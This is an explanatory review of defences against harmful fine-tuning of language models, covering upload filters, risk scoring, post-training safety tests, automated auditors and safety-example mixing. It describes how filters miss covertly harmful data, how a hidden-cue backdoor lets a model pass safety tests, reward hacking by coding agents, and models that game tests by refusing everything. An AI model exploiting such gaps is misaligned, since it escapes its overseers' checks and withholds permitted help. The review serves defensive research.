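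|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 17% | 21% |
| Perspective | 4% | 17% |
| Detoxify | 6% | 27% |

OpenAI's check on fine-tuning uploads let all 100 harmful examples through. Perspective and Detoxify mainly detect abusive language, so they can miss dangerous instructions written in a calm tone. GPT-4, used as a judge, gave every example the worst harmfulness score. It could evidently recognise the harm, but a judge that flagged everything would also have caught all 100, so the result needs a false-alarm rate on harmless examples.

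Newer filters do much better on this kind of data. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe!* (2026), Llama Guard flagged 87 of 100 plainly harmful examples. It missed 13, and ten such examples were enough to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, so a provider that deletes the flagged examples and trains on the rest could still end up with an unsafe model.

Rejecting the whole upload after a single flag is much stricter. If the filter misses 13% of harmful examples and the misses are independent, an upload containing ten of them has about a one in 700 million chance of getting through. The real chance is higher, because a filter that misses one example will tend to miss others like it.

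Such a strict rule causes false alarms. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, ran a newer version of OpenAI's moderation tool on HelpSteer, an ordinary public dataset, and it flagged 10.75% of the examples, including a passage that asked what death is. They also made a version of the dataset in which 1% of the examples were meant to weaken the model's safety, and the tool flagged none of that 1%.

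Other filters raise fewer false alarms. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports false-alarm rates of 0% to 4% on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Further training to catch more harmful requests raised one filter's rate to nearly 10%. A corrected version lowered it to 4.8% but caught fewer harmful requests of one kind.

Even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, a thousand harmless examples would produce ten flags on average, and the chance of none would be about one in 23,000. A provider therefore has to tolerate some flags or have people review them. If it tolerates ten flags per thousand examples, it may also accept an upload with ten harmful examples.

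Filters misjudge answers as well as requests, and the model learns to imitate the answers. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared leading open filters on five public collections of text answers, and the best averaged 79.7 out of 100.

Better filters would still miss text that is harmful only as training data. *GradShield* (2026) compared OpenAI's moderation scores for two harmless and three harmful datasets. The scores didn't clearly separate the milder of the two openly harmful sets from the harmless ones. They failed completely on the third harmful set, which contains nothing explicitly harmful but weakens refusals when a model is trained on it. GradShield's own score, which estimates how harmful it would be to train on an example, was generally higher for all three harmful sets than for the harmless ones.

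### Scoring examples by their effect on the model

Wang and colleagues, who had tracked how harmless training moved Qwen3 8B in two "danger" directions, used those directions to score individual examples. For each example z, they calculate how one gradient step would change every weight matrix that LoRA can adjust. They scale each change to length one and compare it with the danger and safety directions for the same matrix:

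score(z) = Σₘ [ uₘ(z) · dₘ − uₘ(z) · sₘ ]

Here uₘ(z) is the scaled change to matrix m, and dₘ and sₘ are the danger and safety directions. Each dot product is 1 if the two directions match, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A change with a product of 0.3 for danger and −0.1 for safety would add 0.4 to the score. Scaling stops short answers from getting high scores just because they tend to produce large gradients.

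To test the score, Wang and colleagues ranked the examples in Dolly and took five groups of 1,000, from the riskiest to the safest. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each group, with settings chosen to cause strong damage. The table shows the attack success rates, as judged by Llama Guard 3.

| Model | Riskiest | Second | Third | Fourth | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
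| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

The damage fell with every step down the ranking in ten of the twelve combinations of model, dataset and danger direction tested. Earlier methods ranked the same data much less reliably. With the gradient method of He and colleagues, the damage to Qwen was 3.5% for the group ranked riskiest and 15.6% for the group ranked safest.

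A simpler method, a reward model that rates only how safe each answer is, came closer to the new score. Its average gap between the riskiest and safest groups was 43.8 percentage points, compared with 49.9 for the new score, but it was worse at ordering the groups in between. For a provider that only wants to remove the worst examples, the new score's extra precision may not justify the extra work.

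That work includes collecting a lot of labelled data. Wang and colleagues used 10,000 preference pairs to find the safety direction and 3,000 harmful examples to find a danger direction. A provider could reuse the directions for every customer, and scores from one model can be used for another. Scores from Qwen3 8B correctly ordered the groups for Qwen3 32B, where attack success fell from 28.9% for the riskiest group to 2.0% for the safest. They also correctly ordered the groups for Llama 3.1 8B, but attack success was still 28.0% for the safest group.

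Filtering by risk also leaves the customer with less training data. The third group for Llama 3.1 still led to an attack success rate of 37.5%, so based on these figures, a cautious provider would have to discard more than half of Dolly.

Hu, Shen and colleagues avoid a fixed cut-off by changing each example's influence during training. Their Bayesian Data Scheduler, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, describe, trains the model on safety examples and the customer's data together. Each customer example i has a number wᵢ, which determines its share sᵢ of the total weight:

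sᵢ = exp(wᵢ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ)

After each step, the program compares the loss on the example, ℓᵢ, with the weighted average loss:

change in wᵢ ∝ −sᵢ (ℓᵢ − Σₖ sₖ ℓₖ)

If three examples have equal shares and losses of 0.5, 0.5 and 2.0, the average loss is 1.0, so the first two gain weight and the third loses it. Harmful answers tend to have high losses because the safety examples push the model towards refusal at the same time. The method is Bayesian in that it treats the weights as unknown quantities to infer from both datasets. It adds a little random noise to each update to sample likely values.

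In the main experiment, Llama 2 7B learned to classify the sentiment of film reviews from 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. After fine-tuning without a defence, the model gave harmful answers to 33.7% of test requests. With the scheduler and 1,000 safety examples, that rate was 1.2%, and accuracy on the task was slightly higher (93.7%, up from 93.1%). With only 100 safety examples, the rate of harmful answers stayed below 2%. The method needs no harmful examples of its own, so it needs far less labelled data than the risk score.

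Training on the safety examples probably accounts for part of this protection. Lisa, an earlier defence, also uses safety examples but doesn't weight the customer's data. With Lisa, 23.7% of answers in the same test were harmful, so the weighting seems to help a great deal. But the safety examples, the harmful training data and the test requests all came from versions of one collection, BeaverTails, which may have made the harmful examples easier to recognise than a real customer's would be. Hu and colleagues do report similarly low rates of harmful answers, though, around 1%, for harmful data unlike their safety examples.

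Separate weights for each example must be inferred again for every new dataset, so Hu and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the weights from the text. They trained it on the film reviews and used it unchanged on a dataset of news articles. The resulting language model gave harmful answers 2.8% of the time.

### Testing the finished model

Testing a model after training can catch damage from any cause, including data that no filter would flag. The test needs only harmful requests, since a judge decides whether each answer is safe. Microsoft tests a customer's model before making it available for deployment. Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note* defines the result as a defect rate, the share of test answers whose severity exceeds a threshold.

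Vishnubhotla and colleagues examined how much a test's design can affect its result. Of their 1,840 harmful requests, 440 came from Sorry-Bench, 200 from XSTest and 700 from BeaverTails. The other 500 were BeaverTails requests that GPT-4o had labelled as clearly malicious. They checked 100 of GPT-4o's labels by hand and agreed with 78.

They measured harm with Llama Guard 3 and compliance with a classifier trained on 2,640 hand-labelled examples. The two results can differ. For example, an answer that explains the dangers of a request without giving usable instructions can count as compliance but not as harm. When Llama 3.2 1B was trained on Alpaca, harmful answers became less common between the first epoch and the fifth, while compliance rose overall.

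The measured change in safety also depends on which requests are used to test the model. The maths-trained Llama 3.1 model became safer by one set of requests and less safe by another, so a provider that used only one set could honestly report either an improvement or a decline.

Llama Guard's tendency to label one-letter answers unsafe also distorted the results for Qwen3 4B. After the model was trained on multiple-choice science questions, its measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. It had lost the ability to hold an ordinary conversation, and Llama Guard scored this as a loss of safety.

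To detect the problem, Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when another language model finds a text improbable. For an answer of T tokens, it is

perplexity = exp[ −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

A perplexity of 20 means the second model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Versions of Qwen3 4B with higher perplexity also tended to have higher measured harmfulness. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity with every safety score. They also suggest rewriting the test to match the customer's task, so that a model trained on multiple-choice questions gets harmful requests as multiple-choice questions.

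### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a model fulfils a share p of harmful requests. The chance that it fulfils none of n independent test requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, a clean result rules out only those values of p for which this chance is below 5%. The highest rate it still allows is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Test requests, with no failures | Highest rate still allowed |
|---|---|
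| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 330 | 0.9% |
| 1,840 | 0.16% |

The 330-request test from 2023 has only 30 requests per category, so a model that refuses every malware request in the test, for example, could still fulfil nearly a tenth of malware requests in general. An overall fulfilment rate of 0.9% would mean 9,000 fulfilled requests per million harmful ones.

Small tests also make it hard to compare models. If a model fulfils 10% of 330 requests, the 95% margin of error is about three percentage points. A gap of three or four points between two such models could easily be due to chance.

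These calculations assume that the test requests are a random sample of what users will ask, which they never are. They also assume that the judge makes no mistakes, but a judge that wrongly labels 2% of safe answers as harmful would count about seven failures in 330 answers from a completely safe model.

Larger tests help, but Skapars and Manino (2026) point out in *BLOOM-WILT* that a model in use has orders of magnitude more conversations than any test can simulate. Their method searches for rare behaviour by having one model talk to the model under test and adjust its approach according to how earlier conversations scored. It also shifts the tested model's next-token probabilities towards the behaviour. It did better than the method it builds on in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour. Such a search can show that a model is capable of a behaviour, but not how often users would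 meet it.

A model can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing every request. It would be useless, but it would pass any test made up only of harmful requests. A provider therefore also needs to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. XSTest includes 250 harmless requests for this purpose.

The check after training must also measure accuracy on the customer's task. Hu and colleagues tried two other formulas for weighting the customer's data, and both steadily reduced the weight of every example, harmful or not. The resulting models stayed safe but learned the task poorly, so a safety test alone would have passed them.

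Someone can also train a model to pass a safety test and misbehave only when it meets a hidden cue.

### Automated audits

An auditor that examines both the training data and the model can use each to test suspicions raised by the other. Egler and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, as the auditor. It could read the training examples, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run the 330-request test in its standard form or adapted to patterns in the data. It then rated the risk of the fine-tuning job from 0 to 10.

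They tested it on eight models fine-tuned with malicious intent and five fine-tuned on harmless data, all based on OpenAI models, and audited each model 20 times. The table shows the share of audits of malicious models that raised an alarm, with the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of either 0% or 1%.

| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test | 0.6% | 19.4% |
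| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| The same, with an adapted safety test | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools, including a summary of all the data | 6.2% | 56.2% |

The best result, 56.2%, is well above what the standard safety test achieved alone, but nearly half the audits still missed a malicious model. More tools didn't always help, because they also led the auditor to give some harmless models high scores.

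Some of those scores were arguably correct. A model trained on text in Kashmiri, a language with little training data, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests. Egler and colleagues counted an alarm about this model as false because its fine-tuning data were harmless, but a provider might want to know about the failures. Other alarms were clear mistakes, such as treating a dataset about proteins and disease as false medical information.

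The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain. It comes from one false alarm in 100 audits, which is compatible with a true rate of more than 4%, and the audits covered only five models. Egler and colleagues also set the threshold on the same audits they used to measure performance, which tends to make performance look better than it is.

Even an actual false-positive rate of 1% would be a problem if malicious customers are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 fine-tuning jobs are malicious. The auditor would catch about 56 of them and raise 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 19 would point to a malicious job. That might be good enough to choose jobs for a person to review, but not to reject customers automatically.

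A simple audit cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning itself, so a provider could afford several. Egler and colleagues had another copy of Claude review ten audits of the same model and investigate further. This raised detection without false alarms from 5.6% to 49.4%, using only the training data and questions to both models. Newer models may well be better auditors, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

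In the later *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and found that audit success varied greatly with how they had trained the behaviour in. Models trained on documents describing the behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it. Supervised fine-tuning data normally consist of demonstrations, so fine-tuning services are likely to face the harder case.

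An audit's results also depend on what the auditor is told beforehand. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used an automated auditor to test coding agents for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly). Giving the auditor only the abstract of a related benchmark made it find more reward hacking. The effect disappeared when they framed the same behaviour differently, so providers can't safely compare audits that used different instructions.

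A newer method uses fine-tuning as a test. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), researchers briefly trained between 3% and 25% of a model's weights on a suspected behaviour. Afterwards, the behaviour was easier to see in models that already had a hidden tendency towards it than in models that didn't. The auditor needs to know which behaviour to look for, but not which prompt triggers it.

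## Adding safety examples to the training data

To keep fine-tuning from damaging a model's refusals, a provider can mix safety examples into the customer's data, so that the model learns to refuse harmful requests while it learns the customer's task. This is the simplest defence that changes the training itself. Testing the finished model can only detect the damage. Safety examples are expensive to collect, and too many of them make a model refuse harmless requests, so much of the research is about making a small number of them more effective.

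### The combined loss

Suppose a customer uploads n examples and the provider adds m safety examples. The mixing ratio, r = m / (n + m), is the safety examples' share of the whole. If every example counts equally, training minimises

L(θ) = (1 − r) L_user(θ) + r L_safe(θ)

where L_user is the average loss on the customer's examples and L_safe is the average loss on the safety examples. The provider can also set the balance directly by minimising

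L_user(θ) + λ L_safe(θ)

The weight λ determines how much the safety examples count relative to the customer's task. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning with no defence. Simply mixing m safety examples with n others is equivalent to setting λ = m/n, so 600 safety examples among 20,000 others give a weight of 0.03. Raising λ protects refusals better but pulls the updates further from what the customer wants. It has much the same effect as repeating the safety examples, so it doesn't add any new topics.

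Safety examples with a weight of only 0.03 can still matter, because they push harder on the model as its refusals weaken. The push is one minus the probability that the model gives to the opening of a refusal. When that probability is 99%, the push is 0.01 and hardly interferes with the customer's task. If fine-tuning lowers the probability to 50%, the push rises to 0.5, which is fifty times as strong.

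### How many examples it takes

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers, had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe replies, and reworded the questions as instructions. They then added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary ones from Alpaca and trained three models on each mixture with LoRA.

Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, which is where the often-quoted figure of 3%, or about 600 examples, comes from. The loss in general ability was negligible. Even with 2,000 safety examples, the smaller LLaMA model scored 77.1% on a reading test, compared with 77.2% without any.

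These models had no prior safety training, so the experiment shows that a few hundred safety examples can teach a model to refuse. It didn't test whether such examples can preserve refusals in a model that has already learned them, which is what a fine-tuning service needs.

Qi and colleagues tested this in 2023 by adding some of the same safety examples when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table shows the share of harmful answers, with the number of safety examples in brackets. The second dataset had no explicitly harmful content but trained the model to obey.

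| Customer's data | No safety examples | Fewest | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 91.8% | 72.1% (10) | 26.4% (50) | 23.0% (100) |
| 10 examples of obedience | 87.3% | 43.3% (3) | 40.0% (5) | 13.0% (10) |
| Alpaca | 31.8% | 21.8% (250) | 19.7% (500) | 22.1% (1,000) |

Safety examples helped in every case, but none of the fine-tuned models became as safe as the original, which gave harmful answers to 1.8% of requests with the first dataset's system prompt and 5.5% with Alpaca's. With Alpaca, going from 250 to 1,000 examples made no difference beyond the margin of error. Qi and colleagues weren't surprised by this, because the original model had learned to refuse through RLHF, while the added examples only gave the fine-tuned models answers to imitate. The safety examples may also have covered too few of the topics in the test.

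Mixing enough ordinary safety examples into the fine-tuning data can almost fully protect a model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorAlign*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success for the attacker. The attack success rate (ASR) was 34.9% with 11 safety examples, 33.1% with 100, 9.8% with 200 and 4.7% with 300. Getting close to the original model's 3.3% therefore took about three safety examples for every harmful one.

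### Different prompts in training and in use

Some defences rely on the model behaving differently under different system prompts, the instructions that come before a conversation. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues proposed the simplest of these, "pure tuning, safe testing" (PTST), in 2024. PTST needs no safety examples. The provider fine-tunes the model without a safety prompt and adds one only when people use the model, in the hope that fine-tuning mostly changes behaviour under the prompt used in training.

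PTST offers little protection against harmful data. In *SPARD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on maths problems plus a tenth as many harmful examples. Across four sets of harmful examples, PTST lowered the average attack success rate only from 87.9% to 74.6%. Compliance learned from openly harmful examples evidently carries over to a new prompt.

BackdoorAlign combines a change of prompt with a few safety examples. It borrows its method from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker trains a model to misbehave when it meets a hidden cue. Here the cue triggers refusals. The provider generates a secret prefix s of 150 random tokens and puts it before the system prompt in the safety examples only:

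L(θ) = − Σ_user log p_θ(y | x) − Σ_safe log p_θ(y | s, x)

The model learns to associate the prefix with safe answers. Any harmful examples in the customer's data strengthen the association, because they show the model complying only when the prefix is absent. The provider then adds the prefix to every conversation without showing it to the user. The table shows attack success rates after training on 100 harmful examples.

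| Defence | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| None | 94.9% | 75.6% |
| 11 ordinary safety examples | 34.9% | 60.0% |
| 11 safety examples with the prefix | 3.6% | 14.9% |

Eleven safety examples with the prefix protected Llama 2 slightly better than 300 without it. The prefix has to be present both in training and when the model is used. When Wang and colleagues trained a model with the prefix but left it out during use, the attack success rate (ASR) was 26.2%. When they added the prefix during use to a model trained on ordinary safety examples, the ASR was still 33.1%. A prefix of random tokens worked better than a meaningful prompt of similar length, which gave an ASR of 7.3%. Users might also guess a meaningful prompt and upload data that breaks its link with refusals.

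The defence reduced task quality slightly. Wang and colleagues mixed the 100 harmful examples with 1,000 examples of an ordinary task and scored the results by word overlap with a reference answer, from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.48 to 0.46 for dialogue summaries and from 0.95 to 0.91 for database queries. Ordinary safety examples lowered the scores nearly as much, to 0.47 and 0.92. With the defence, the ASR fell from 72.0% to 10.5% for summaries and from 55.6% to 6.9% for queries, so the protection was somewhat weaker than with harmful data alone. The provider must also process 150 extra tokens in every conversation.

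The method would probably work less well in practice than the 3.6% suggests. The eleven requests came from the same collection as the test, one for each of its 11 categories of harm. Wang and colleagues probably kept the two sets separate, since the published percentages fit a test of 275 requests rather than the full 330. But a provider can't usually match its examples so closely to what attackers will ask. With eleven safety examples written by a language model instead, the ASR was 20.7%, which is still better than 34.9% but no longer close to the original model's.

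### Matching the format and style of the task

Safety examples protect a model better when they resemble the requests it will receive. Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained on safety examples written as questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the same questions reworded as instructions.

An attacker can exploit this gap. *Do as I do (Safely)* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) studied datasets with checkable answers, such as multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on them in their usual form did not harm its safety. But fine-tuning on the same harmless tasks, presented differently, made the model comply with harmful requests in most cases. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at most 0.61% of the examples in any of these datasets.

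Their defence, Paraphrase, has another language model rewrite the safety examples in the format and style of the customer's data. On PIQA, a dataset of questions about everyday physical tasks, making 1% of the mixture rewritten examples usually brought the attack success rate below 5%. For one of the attacks, ordinary safety examples never brought it below 40%, even when they made up half of the mixture. PIQA has about 16,000 training examples, so 1% is still about 160 safety examples.

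Eiras and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 with a mixing ratio of 10%. Without a defence, the three attacks had success rates of 56.0%, 29.4% and 28.3%. Ordinary safety examples reduced these to 23.8%, 0% and 12.1%, and rewritten examples reduced all three to 0%. Accuracy on the unaltered task rose slightly, from 86.9% to 89.1%, but under one attack it fell from 76.1% to 68.8%.

One drawback of rewriting the safety examples is that the provider may have to redo the whole set for every customer. The rewritten examples also generally caused more over-refusal than ordinary ones, though the original Llama 2 over-refused even more, rejecting 78% of 50 harmless requests from XSTest. Eiras and colleagues also point out that an attacker could design training data to corrupt the rewriting, so that the language model replaces the safe answers with harmful ones.

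In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on harmless requests for poems made it especially likely to fulfil harmful requests for poems. The same was true of lists. Their defence, SafeStyle, adds 50 safety examples in the same style as the customer's data. For a varied dataset, GPT-4o identifies the phrases that set the style of each request and adds some of the common ones to the safety examples.

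The table shows how much the ASR of Llama 3.1 8B changed, in percentage points, after training on 10,000 requests for poems, 10,000 requests for legal documents, or the general datasets Dolly and Alpaca. For the two single-style datasets, the test requests matched the training data's style.

| Defence | Poems | Legal documents | Dolly | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +39.4 | +56.7 | +41.6 | +4.8 |
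| Safety prompt at use (PTST) | +11.2 | +31.0 | +11.2 | −4.5 |
| Ordinary safety examples | +16.6 | +9.6 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
| Paraphrase | +22.4 | +8.6 | −3.7 | −1.4 |
| SafeStyle | −1.5 | −8.6 | −4.5 | −4.9 |

SafeStyle was the only one of these methods that prevented any increase in all four cases. Its advantage was large for the single-style datasets but less than one percentage point for Dolly, where ordinary safety examples worked almost as well. A company that trains a model to draft contracts would therefore have more reason to match styles than one that trains on a general mixture of requests. Models trained with SafeStyle improved somewhat less at their intended task. Training on legal documents raised the model's score for writing them by 16.4 points with SafeStyle, compared with 19.7 without a defence.

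Xiao and colleagues used only harmless fine-tuning data in these experiments, so their results don't show that 50 examples would withstand an attack.

### Choosing relevant and varied examples

A provider with a large pool of safety examples can choose a different subset for each customer. SPARD does this and also replaces the fixed weight λ with a correction that adapts during training.

After each step on the customer's data, the program measures the safety loss at the new weights, θ⁺. If the loss is at or below a threshold τ, the program leaves the weights alone. Otherwise it moves them in the direction that lowers the safety loss:

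θ_new = θ⁺ − α g_safe, with α = min[ (L_safe(θ⁺) − τ) / ‖g_safe‖², α_max ]

A small step of size α along this direction lowers the safety loss by about α‖g_safe‖², so the fraction in the formula is the step size needed to bring the loss back to τ. The cap α_max prevents large steps that could hurt performance on the customer's task.

To choose the safety examples, SPARD represents each text as a list of numbers, an embedding, taken from the model's final layer. The relevance qᵢ of safety example i is its cosine similarity to the closest example in the customer's data. The chance of choosing a set C is then proportional to

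(product of qᵢ^(2β) over C) × det(K_C)

The matrix K_C contains the similarities between the examples in C, and its determinant is larger when the examples differ more from one another. The exponent β sets the weight given to relevance, and Chen and colleagues used β = 4.

For two examples with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². Suppose both have a relevance of 0.95 but are near-duplicates, with s = 0.9. The set's score is 0.95⁸ × 0.95⁸ × 0.19, or about 0.084. If the second example instead has a relevance of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.3 to the first, the score is 0.95⁸ × 0.80⁸ × 0.91, or about 0.101. The less relevant but more varied pair therefore scores higher. In practice, the program builds the set one example at a time, adding the one that raises the score most.

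Chen and colleagues tested SPARD with a safety set 3% as large as the customer's data. The harmful examples came from two public collections, BeaverTails and LatHarmful, each as both questions and instructions. GPT-4o mini graded the answers from 1 to 5, and any grade above 2 counted as a successful attack. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on maths problems plus a tenth as many harmful examples.

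| Defence | BeaverTails, questions | BeaverTails, instructions | LatHarmful, instructions | LatHarmful, questions | Average | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8% | 36.1% | 7.9% | 6.5% | 19.0% | 77.7% |
| None | 83.6% | 79.5% | 91.9% | 96.7% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| PTST | 62.4% | 70.2% | 82.4% | 83.5% | 74.6% | 85.1% |
| 3% random safety examples | 65.6% | 66.2% | 76.8% | 85.7% | 73.6% | 86.3% |
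| SPARD | 10.0% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 7.3% | 9.4% | 85.8% |

SPARD kept nearly all of the gain in maths and left the model safer, on average, than before fine-tuning. On Llama 3.2 3B, it also cut the average attack success rate from 91.4% to 12.1%. It added only 8% to the training time.

Most of SPARD's protection came from its correction step. When Chen and colleagues mixed SPARD's chosen examples into ordinary fine-tuning, the average attack success rate was 74.9%, no better than with random examples. With the correction step, the rate was about 16% for both random examples and the most relevant ones. Balancing relevance with variety lowered it to 9.4%. Choosing examples well therefore helps only if the training method makes enough use of them.

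The test also favours SPARD's selection rule. Chen and colleagues drew the pool of safety examples from the same portions of the same two collections as the harmful examples, so some requests may have appeared in both. They measured relevance against the whole upload, including its harmful examples. A refusal has little in common with a school maths problem, so the rule probably worked mainly by selecting safety examples that resembled the attacker's harmful examples. It would find fewer of these if the attack concerned a topic missing from the pool.

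A provider without a large pool of safety examples can generate one. *GR-SAP* (2026) uses synthetic safety examples in place of the original alignment data, with a mixing ratio of 10%. Where possible, half of the synthetic examples used are "difficult" cases, from requests that first drew an unsafe answer. Such cases usually make up less than a tenth of the synthetic data, so random sampling would include few of them.

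### Too many refusals

Bianchi and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 safety examples and 20,000 others. It gave over-cautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest requests, such as how to kill weeds. They suspected that the training data contained too few harmless requests that sound dangerous. Without such requests, a model can lower its loss by refusing anything that contains an alarming word.

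Later results support this explanation. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested pairing each harmful training request with a harmless one worded like a jailbreak. In a model with 8 billion weights, this cut the refusal rate for similarly worded harmless requests from 74–84% to 30–51%, and for plain harmless requests from about a third to about a sixth. The attack success rate for jailbreaks rose by three to five percentage points, a fairly small increase, but the model still refused far too often for most businesses.

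Ordinary data also help limit over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) expanded the refusal data for a small Brazilian model without adding any general examples. General examples fell from about 49% of the mixture to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled, although the test had only 34 requests. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) got the best balance from equal numbers of safety examples and examples against over-refusal, 1,200 of each, which doubles the amount of data to collect.

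The wording of the safe answers also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares training on refusal statements with training on only the reasons why a request is harmful. With 256 to 2,048 safety examples, models trained on the reasons refused fewer harmless requests. Apologies may spread to harmless requests so easily because the same apology fits any request, whereas a reason has to refer to the request's content.

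### Where added examples fail

Simply mixing in safety examples becomes less reliable as the number of harmful examples grows, because the two sets pull the model in opposite directions. If the model couldn't tell the two kinds of request apart, it would minimise the loss by complying at a rate equal to the harmful examples' share of the two sets. With a hundred of each, it would comply 50% of the time. Qi and colleagues measured 23.0%, probably because the model started with a strong tendency to refuse, but this is still far from safe.

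The provider doesn't know how many harmful examples an upload contains, so it can't match the number of safety examples to them. If three safety examples per harmful one were always necessary, as they were for Llama 2, an upload of 10,000 examples with a poison ratio of 10% would need 3,000 safety examples. That many could cause over-refusal and interfere with the customer's task. The damage can also increase while the poison ratio stays the same. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) kept the ratio at 20% and found that larger sets of maths data made models better at maths but less safe.

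More safety examples don't help if they are of poor quality or cover too little. *DataRx* (2026) reports experiments with two sources of safety data for models fine-tuned on maths. Adding more examples from BeaverTails made the models less safe, possibly because some of the answers were of low quality. A few examples from Aegis cut the ASR considerably, but adding more sometimes raised it again. The paper suggests that the models fitted the particular risks in the examples and didn't learn to refuse others. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a related limit for SPARD. If the customer's subject is far from anything in the safety pool, all the relevance scores are about equal, so the rule can select only for variety.

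Safety examples can help to hide an attack. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that all contained a hidden cue, together with 100 ordinary safety examples. The model gave harmful answers to only 4.2% of test requests without the cue, but to 63.3% of those with it. The safety examples had trained it to refuse when the cue was absent. A provider that adds its own safety examples to such an upload would strengthen this behaviour and make the finished model more likely to pass a safety test.

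An attacker who fine-tunes an open-weight model can leave out the safety examples. Anyone who has a copy of a model trained with BackdoorAlign can also run it without the prefix. Qi and colleagues suggest that open-source training software could mix in safety examples by default, which would at least protect well-meaning users.

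## Limiting what training can change

Safety examples reward a model for refusing, but they don't limit how training can change its weights. A provider can also restrict those changes directly. Different methods limit the size of each training step, changes to the first words of the answers, the distance from the original weights, the direction of the updates, or changes in the model's internal response to harmful requests. Some of these methods need no safety examples, while one used 5,000 in its published test.

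### Smaller steps and averaged weights

If the customer's data are harmless, better training settings may prevent most of the damage. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that changing the learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps cut the share of harmful answers from 16% to under 5% in experiments with Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. Qi and colleagues had also measured 16% in 2023 after training Llama 2 on Alpaca. The 2025 paper concludes that the loss of safety often comes from poor training settings rather than an unavoidable trade-off.

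In theory, smaller steps help because progress on the task grows in proportion to a small change in the weights, while damage to refusals grows with the square of the change. Halving the change would halve the progress but cut the damage to a quarter.

The same research also used an exponential moving average of the weights. After each step k, the program updates a running average θ̄, which starts at the original model's weights:

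θ̄ₖ = μ θ̄ₖ₋₁ + (1 − μ) θₖ

After k steps, the original weights make up μᵏ of this average. With μ = 0.99, that is 37% after 100 steps but less than 1% after 500. The average therefore keeps the model close to the safe original in a short training run, but in a longer run it mostly smooths out sudden changes in the weights.

Averaging in old weights also slows learning. *EMA Without the Lag* (Block and Zhang, 2025) describes this delay as a general drawback of weight averaging and proposes a correction that removes it. The correction improved results on standard language benchmarks, but it might be a poor choice for safety, where keeping the model close to its old weights is part of the aim.

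Smaller steps and averaging are a sensible default because neither needs safety examples. But these results concern harmless data, and settings that let a model learn a customer's task will usually let it learn from harmful examples too.

### The first tokens of an answer

In their 2025 work on shallow safety training, Qi and colleagues also designed a training loss that restricts how far the first few tokens of an answer can move from the original model's predictions. For the target token at position t, write rₜ for its probability under the fine-tuned model divided by its probability under the original. The loss is

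L = Σₜ (2/βₜ) log(1 + rₜ^(−βₜ))

Its gradient is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient with each token's contribution multiplied by a weight:

wₜ = 2 / (1 + rₜ^βₜ)

At the start, the two models are identical, so every r and every weight is 1. Suppose training then raises a token's probability from 0.1% to 1%, so r = 10. With β = 2, the token's weight falls to 0.02, so the token has almost no further influence on training. With β = 0.1, the weight is still 0.89. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so the model could still learn most of each answer almost normally.

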